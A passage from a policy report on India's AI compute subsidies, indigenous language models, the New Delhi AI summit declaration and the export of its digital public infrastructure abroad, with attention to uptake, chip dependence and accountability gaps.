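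| Models | 20 proposals selected, as of August 2026 | Developers keep the intellectual property |

The GPU count comes from *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026), and the figures on model proposals come from ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

**Computing power.** Private companies own most of the chips and bid to supply them at an hourly price. The government subsidises access for start-ups, researchers and public bodies whose projects it approves. After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 an hour, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The subsidised price of an H100 was ₹92 an hour in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

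The pool has grown quickly from the 15,000 GPUs that Krishnan mentioned in April 2025, but demand has not kept up. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake", and the government is likely to encourage the suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. By August it had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in about ten days of running continuously. That total may leave out separate allocations for teams training large models, so actual use could be much higher.

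Two weeks later, the same newspaper, Business Standard, described a shortage in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026). Founders and investors complained of waiting three or four months for GPUs, and Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay said the company had been promised chips in three to six months. Both reports can be true, because the mission may be offering the wrong thing to the firms with the most demand. These companies mostly want chips of their own, or capacity they can count on, whereas the mission offers subsidised hours to projects that pass an application.

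In the latest bidding round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the winners in advance and hand it out as people apply. This moves the risk of too few users from the suppliers to the taxpayer.

AIKosh has grown even faster, from just over 300 datasets in April 2025 to more than 7,500 ten months later. By December 2025 it had 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, or only three or four downloads for each dataset now on the platform. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government has its priorities backwards. He cites an analyst's estimate that computing subsidies take over 40 per cent of the budget. Chips, he argues, get cheaper without India's help and soon go out of date, but nobody else will pay to record India's less common languages. His case for funding data is persuasive, and Nilekani also asked for data in 2023.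 His case against subsidising chips is weaker while companies are queuing for them, though the low uptake of the subsidised pool supports it.

The IndiaAI Mission has backed, among others, Sarvam AI's models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and the multilingual models of BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. The newest is Chariot-1, launched on 26 November 2026, which includes a language model and a tool that produces speech in English and ten Indian languages. Its developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters so that the model can use what the languages have in common. According to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), Indian text then takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens (the small units of text a model processes) than with OpenAI's method, and performance on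 Indian languages improves by 5 to 8 per cent for the same computing power. Since running a model costs more as the number of tokens rises, this could bring the cost closer to Nilekani's one rupee.

These models are less public than UPI. Any licensed bank can join UPI on the same terms, whereas Sarvam can decide who uses its models and at what price. In June 2026 the government was set to take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That would give taxpayers a small share of any profit but hardly any say over access.

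Participants at the 2025 summit called for AI "sandboxes", where developers can try out systems under supervision, as well as wider access to safety tools and an AI safety institute. The Press Information Bureau's paper covers chips, data centres and nuclear power, but not testing facilities. This omission is strange given Nilekani's worry about machine error. A state choosing a chatbot for farmers would want to know how often each candidate is wrong in Odia or Marathi, and a shared test could be cheaper and more useful than another few thousand GPUs.

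### How far the comparison with UPI goes

UPI spread partly because customers paid nothing to use it. Even at Nilekani's one rupee a question, answering one question a day for 100 million people would cost about ₹36.5 billion a year, over a third of the mission's five-year budget. The target looks achievable for simple questions, since a GPU at ₹65 an hour has to answer only about one a minute to meet it, before any other costs. A spoken question costs more because it may need separate runs to recognise the speech, find the answer and speak it, and an agent that fills in a form may need dozens of runs. AI therefore makes Walia's question about who pays for DPI harder to answer. It is also unclear whether costs are rising or falling overall, since models are getting cheaper to run while data centres and electricity are making infrastructure more expensive, according to Business Standard's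 *AI is getting cheaper to run* (2026).

Standards are less settled too. An app developer can build on UPI and expect a payment message to mean the same thing next year. A department using AI may find that a new model answers the same question differently, and then has to test the service again. Nilekani's advice to keep data independent of any model is sensible, because the data will probably outlast several generations of models. The DPI approach also relies on code that applies a rule the same way every time. A language model can't be relied on to do that, so it is better suited to explaining a rule than to enforcing one.

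The mission had 15 suppliers of computing power by August 2026, and a team can in principle move its work from one to another. Models are harder to swap, though open ones leave the choice with the user. AI lacks UPI's network effect, because a GPU that one team is using is unavailable to others. Shared chips therefore have to be rationed, and someone in government has to decide which projects deserve them.

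### Foreign chips and DeepSeek

The biggest difference is who controls the base layer. Foreign-owned apps handle most UPI payments, but they run on an Indian switch. In AI, India hopes to own the applications but relies on foreign hardware. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips made up over three-quarters of the 18,693 GPUs in the mission's first round, and the other manufacturers that Business Standard names are also American. The IT ministry acknowledged in March 2026 that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

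This dependence was already causing trouble by the 2025 summit. The outgoing Biden administration had introduced the AI Diffusion Rules, which limited how many advanced chips countries such as India could buy. One speaker said the rules were mainly meant to stop China getting chips through third countries and to deal with subsidised data centres in the Gulf. The caps applied to India even though it was not the target. According to Carnegie India, participants in a closed US–India discussion recommended looser caps and simpler procedures. They also wanted the two countries to promote American open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, and to keep those models free of export controls. The following month, the US Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rules. Still, India had learned that a decision in Washington could limit its supply of chips, a risk that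 payment protocols do not carry.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, seemed to offer a way round the problem because it had built a competitive model with relatively modest resources. Nilekani took it as proof of what frugal engineering can do. The summit's panel on DeepSeek agreed, and wanted India to judge AI by its practical effects rather than benchmark scores. But the panel's recommendations were not especially frugal: more computing power within India, more public money, and long-term support for promising start-ups on the pattern of China's "national champions", which is close to the opposite of UPI's open competition. These recommendations appear in Carnegie India's report under the cybersecurity heading, apparently by mistake.

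Open-weight models reduce the dependence on foreign companies, because nobody can easily withdraw a model that an Indian firm has already downloaded, but the models still need chips. Nilekani's strategy works if chips become a commodity that many countries sell, and it looks much riskier if they stay scarce. The queues of October 2026 are evidence against his strategy, though a shortage this year is weak evidence about the next ten.

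### Farms, clinics and classrooms

Carnegie India's Innovation Dialogue on 11 December 2025 was mostly about how AI is used. In its public sessions, people building AI for farming, health and education described how it was affecting lives and what made it hard to scale, according to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025* (2025). Founders of health start-ups from several countries discussed how they protect users' data. Other discussions covered access to computing power and data quality, and Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at India's statistics ministry, set out plans to make computing, datasets, models and talent more widely affordable.

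Sunil Wadhwani said India is the best example of AI being used for public good, according to ThePrint's *Aadhaar, UPI & beyond* (2026). He founded Wadhwani AI, a Mumbai non-profit that develops AI for this purpose, so he knows the field well but also has a stake in it. His reasons were India's record with Aadhaar and UPI, political leadership, officials open to new ideas, and early investment in research and training. He later described DPI as the "data pipelines" and "distribution channels" for AI in health and education, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Social Good Using Technology to Create Real-World Impact*.

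These are all reasons to expect good results, but evidence of them is harder to find. The government counts 62 prototypes and 20 AI solutions deployed in public bodies. In its paper, the Press Information Bureau credits AI with protecting crops, improving farmers' income security and detecting disease early, but gives no figures for harvests, incomes or diagnoses. Bhashini's 1.2 million downloads show some interest, but they don't show how many people used it to get a service they would otherwise have missed.

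Wadhwani qualified his headline claim by saying that very few AI applications have truly scaled, particularly in developing countries, and that the technology is only a fraction of what makes one succeed. Many promising tools fail because their designers didn't allow for how government offices, clinics and schools actually work. Participants in a farming workshop at the April 2025 summit had similarly said that advice had to be accurate, in the farmer's own language and specific to small variations in soil and climate, and that it couldn't add to the cost of growing the crop.

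A state could find out more without much difficulty by introducing a farmers' chatbot in some blocks before others, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint requirement, and comparing how many eligible farmers in each group receive their payments.

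## How does India use the model in its AI diplomacy?

India's DPI diplomacy is based on a few paragraphs that G20 leaders agreed in New Delhi in September 2023. The leaders called DPI "an evolving concept" and wrote only that it "can be built on" open standards and open-source software, so a closed system from a single vendor might also qualify. Rajkotwala and Jadhav's summary of the text is stricter, because it makes open standards part of the definition.

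The leaders "welcomed" a framework for developing and governing DPI, which they called voluntary and suggested. They also welcomed India's plan for an online repository where countries could share their systems. But they only "took note" of the One Future Alliance, India's proposal for training, technical help and funding for DPI in low- and middle-income countries. Diplomats use "took note" to express weaker support than "welcomed", so India got less support for the proposal that would cost money than for the framework and the repository.

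### An American offer and advice for India's AI summit

At the first Innovation Dialogue, in Bengaluru in 2024, Seth Center said India could play a crucial role in helping developing countries adopt DPI and that the United States was keen to be its partner, according to Deccan Herald. Center was then the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Periasamy Kumaran, a senior official at India's foreign ministry, promised technology transfer and support for open-source technology. He also said that DPI combined with AI could become "the backbone" of a more inclusive digital society, much as Nilekani had argued at the December 2023 summit.

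There was little sign of Center's offer at the next summit. By April 2025 the Biden administration had left office and the two governments had a new technology initiative called TRUST. Carnegie India's published recommendations for TRUST cover AI infrastructure, pharmaceutical ingredients and nuclear power, but not DPI.

Participants in April 2025 also advised India on the AI summit it was about to host. They wanted the summit to involve small businesses and countries of the Global South (roughly, the developing world), and to present AI as a tool for development in health, farming and education. On governance, they proposed that India seek voluntary commitments from companies, set up an AI safety institute "rooted in democratic values", and learn from the earlier summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

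The focus of those summits had already shifted away from safety. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks, including catastrophic ones, of the most capable AI systems. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit of February 2025, which India co-chaired, ended with a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain declined to sign.

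### The New Delhi declaration

Participants in the AI Impact Summit agreed on a declaration in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. It does not contain the phrase "digital public infrastructure". The closest wording is "robust digital infrastructure", which is described, along with affordable connectivity, as a prerequisite for using AI. That term is broad enough to include undersea cables as well as Aadhaar.

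The word "safety" is missing too. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", participants recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and suitable policy. They did not mention catastrophic risk, testing before release or safety institutes.

Most of the text is about sharing AI resources and experience. The table lists the main initiatives and the verb participants chose for each.

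| Initiative | Purpose | Participants' response |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources | Took note |
| Global AI Impact Commons | Copying and expanding successful uses of AI | Took note |
| Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice | Recognised its development |
| International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Pooling research capacity | Took note |
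| Principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers for AI | Took note |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the fairly short text, and countries that endorsed the text do not have to supply chips or datasets to anyone. Participants did not "welcome" any of the initiatives, so India's AI proposals got weaker language than the G20 had given its DPI framework. But like the G20's DPI repository, the two commons let countries find and adapt what others have built.

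The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a draft that officials circulated to EU delegations on 10 February. The draft is nearly identical to the final text and contains neither "digital public infrastructure" nor "safety", so the omission of DPI was not a last-minute concession. India may have given up the phrase earlier to win wider support, or it may never have proposed it.

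India won wide support for the New Delhi Declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the number of endorsers at 88 on 21 February. A list on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has 89 names: 87 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The endorsers include China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to endorse the Paris summit's declaration. A text that all of them could accept was never likely to require much of anyone. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are not among the 89, a notable gap for a summit aimed at the developing world.

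### How far the Global Technology Summit shaped it

The best-documented link is the Innovation Dialogue of December 2025, an official preparatory event for the AI Impact Summit. According to Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, the organisers wanted to generate ideas for the AI summit's working groups and inform the groups' "zero drafts", the first versions of their documents. The event therefore had a way to influence policy, but showing that it did would require a passage or project that the working groups added after the dialogue and that can be traced back to it.

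The declaration only partly matches the advice of April 2025. Participants in New Delhi did concentrate on development and on training workers. But the declaration leaves out the safety institute and the proposed regulatory sandboxes and financing models, and it mentions company commitments only in general terms, as "industry-led voluntary measures". It also doesn't use the phrase "Global South".

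Even where the summit's recommendations match official positions, participants may simply have agreed with the government. Two months before the April discussions, India had already argued in Paris for wider access to AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, had announced an Indian AI safety institute in January 2025, so on that point participants were recommending existing policy. Because the foreign ministry co-hosts the summit, it is hard to tell whether officials pick up ideas there or bring their own.

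Carnegie India similarly tried to influence the G20 negotiations. Its director co-wrote the 2023 essay for diplomats on the DPI approach while India held the presidency, but the essay's effect on the leaders' text is not on record.

### Agreements with at least 24 countries

Outside the declaration, India still promotes DPI by name, mostly through agreements with individual countries. In July 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that it had signed memoranda with ten countries, including Armenia, Kenya, Cuba and Papua New Guinea. The number had reached 23 before the AI Impact Summit, according to IANS's *India's DPI model emerging as key pillar of digital diplomacy* (2026), and 24 by 6 March, according to PIB's *India’s Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), a government paper. At least ten of the memoranda are more than two years old, although Rajkotwala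 and Jadhav write that India signed them "in the past months".

Such a memorandum is a promise to cooperate, and a government can sign one without building anything. Cuba, Kenya, Laos and the United Arab Emirates have separate memoranda on DigiLocker, according to the trade magazine Elets eGov. The Indian government also runs India Stack Global, a website that offers 18 of its digital platforms to other countries.

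In July 2026, Open Source For You's *MeitY, MEA Drive Global Rollout As 25 Nations Pilot India’s DPI* cited a senior foreign ministry official as confirming that 25 countries were piloting parts of the Indian system. The magazine's examples of early pilots and "interoperability arrangements" include FranceConnect, France's own login for public services. If the 25 include links of that sort, fewer than 25 countries are trying out Indian systems at home.

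Sri Lanka has taken up more than one part of the model. India agreed in 2022 to help pay for a Sri Lankan digital identity system. UPI went live there in February 2024, and in April 2025 the two governments signed a general agreement on sharing digital systems that can serve a whole population.

Only the payment link is clearly in use in Sri Lanka. An Indian visitor can scan a shop's QR code and pay from an Indian bank account, but Sri Lankans do not use UPI to pay one another. The Indian government says UPI is "operational" in eight countries, but the PIB paper describes the benefit as cross-border payments, which a country can accept without adopting anything like UPI for itself.

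Hans Wijayasuriya, who represented Sri Lanka's government on a panel at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, said that clean data, reliable registers and capable institutions had to come before AI. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI in Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he expected "big advances on DPI and AI" within two or three years. His immediate problems were keeping skilled people, building a minimum of AI infrastructure under national control, and setting up data protection bodies that the public trusts. An Indian memorandum can help with training, but it can do little to stop skilled people from leaving Sri Lanka.

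### The BRICS offer

On 20 August 2026 India made a broader offer to BRICS, a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China and Russia. Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani, the junior communications minister, called DPI a necessity for sustainable development in the Global South. He proposed that members share modular, open-source frameworks to avoid expensive licences, according to IANS's *Digital public infrastructure key to sustainable development across Global South* (2026). He also wanted joint training, so that these countries would be fairly represented in the bodies that set technical standards.

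Brazil already has Pix and China has its own huge payment networks, so the offer probably matters more to a member like Ethiopia. Free software would help there, but someone would still have to pay for servers, engineers and fraud control, as Walia pointed out at the December summit.

India has not published Aadhaar's core software, though Rajkotwala and Jadhav describe the platform underlying Aadhaar as open-source and write that a government can build an identity database on it. Countries that want an open system often use MOSIP, a separate platform that an institute in Bengaluru developed along similar lines. They get many of the same design ideas, but not the code used to identify more than a billion Indians.

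### Jaishankar in 2025 and 2026

S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister, is the most prominent advocate of DPI abroad. According to Carnegie India, he presented DPI at the April 2025 summit as a model for developing nations and said India could leapfrog by taking new technological paths instead of repeating other countries' steps. That October, at an event leading up to the AI Impact Summit, he said countries of the Global South looked to India's DPI for inspiration, according to Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape*.

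He spoke rather differently at the tenth summit on 3 December 2026. According to Open Magazine, he said the world was moving towards an "unstable equilibrium" because technology now spreads too quickly for a few governments to control it, as they once controlled nuclear and space technology. He cited the use of AI by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. He said India should respond by building national capability, reliable supply chains and trusted partnerships. According to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran (2026), he also said that technology had become central to the Quad, India's grouping with the United States, Japan and Australia, which began with a very different agenda.

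Dainik Jagran's report of the speech does not mention DPI, but a short news report is poor evidence of what a speaker left out. Other evidence suggests that Jaishankar hasn't changed his mind about DPI. A month earlier, he had praised it at a Commonwealth meeting in Antigua and Barbuda, one of the first ten countries to sign an agreement with India. He wrote afterwards that "the Indian example is instructive," according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar highlights value of digital public infrastructure for good governance*. Partnership was not a new theme for him, since in 2025 he had already called for judicious technology partnerships that balance sovereignty against strategic need.

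The difference may have more to do with India's position in each field. India has something to teach other countries about DPI and can be generous in sharing it. In AI, it also has to buy chips from abroad, so it worries about supply chains and which partners will keep selling to it.

### Exporting a system that Indian law does not define

Rajkotwala and Jadhav object that India is offering other countries a kind of system that no Indian statute defines. They worry more about the lack of legal duties than the lack of a definition. NPCI decides who may join UPI and on what terms, yet no law classifies it as a regulator, and citizens can't use the Right to Information Act to find out how it makes those decisions. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry recommended spreading NPCI's ownership more widely and separating its regulatory role from its infrastructure. Nobody acted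 on the recommendations, which were not binding.

Their other example is Digi Yatra, which uses facial recognition to check in airline passengers. The government said that passengers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with the airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app was also sending data to Amazon servers associated with the vendor that built it. By then millions of people had used it. India's data protection act requires impact assessments and independent audits only from organisations that the government has named "significant data fiduciaries", and running a DPI system does not automatically make an operator one. Digi Yatra's foundation and its former vendor are now disputing ownership of the software in the Delhi High Court.

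In 2025 Digi Yatra's chief executive said the organisation wanted "DPI status" so that it could expand into hotels, offices and examinations. It is unclear who could grant this status. But the remark shows that the label has commercial value, and a company can currently seek it without taking on new obligations.

A country can regulate each system without defining digital public infrastructure (DPI) as a whole. In India, Aadhaar has its own act, the Reserve Bank supervises UPI, and the data protection act covers both. People now also apply the term DPI to forest registries and electricity grids, so a single statute for all of them could easily be too vague to help. An Indian definition would also have no force in Kenya or Sri Lanka, which must protect people under their own laws. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme told a panel at the AI Impact Summit that his agency was helping several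 countries apply a "universal DPI safeguards framework", and that it works better the earlier a government starts.

This answers the complaint about the definition fairly well, but not the one about accountability. The UN framework is guidance, so governments can ignore it. The G20 text is no stronger. Leaders recognised that DPI which respects privacy and human rights "can foster resilience", but did not require DPI to respect them. The Indian government describes trust as one of the "operational realities" of its DPI, and a foreign official could reasonably ask who has verified that claim.

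India could close much of the gap without defining DPI. The government can already name the operators of its largest systems as significant data fiduciaries, which would require yearly audits and impact assessments, and Parliament could extend the Right to Information Act to bodies such as NPCI. Without waiting for either step, a partner country could require in its own agreement that an independent expert test the system before launch and publish the results.
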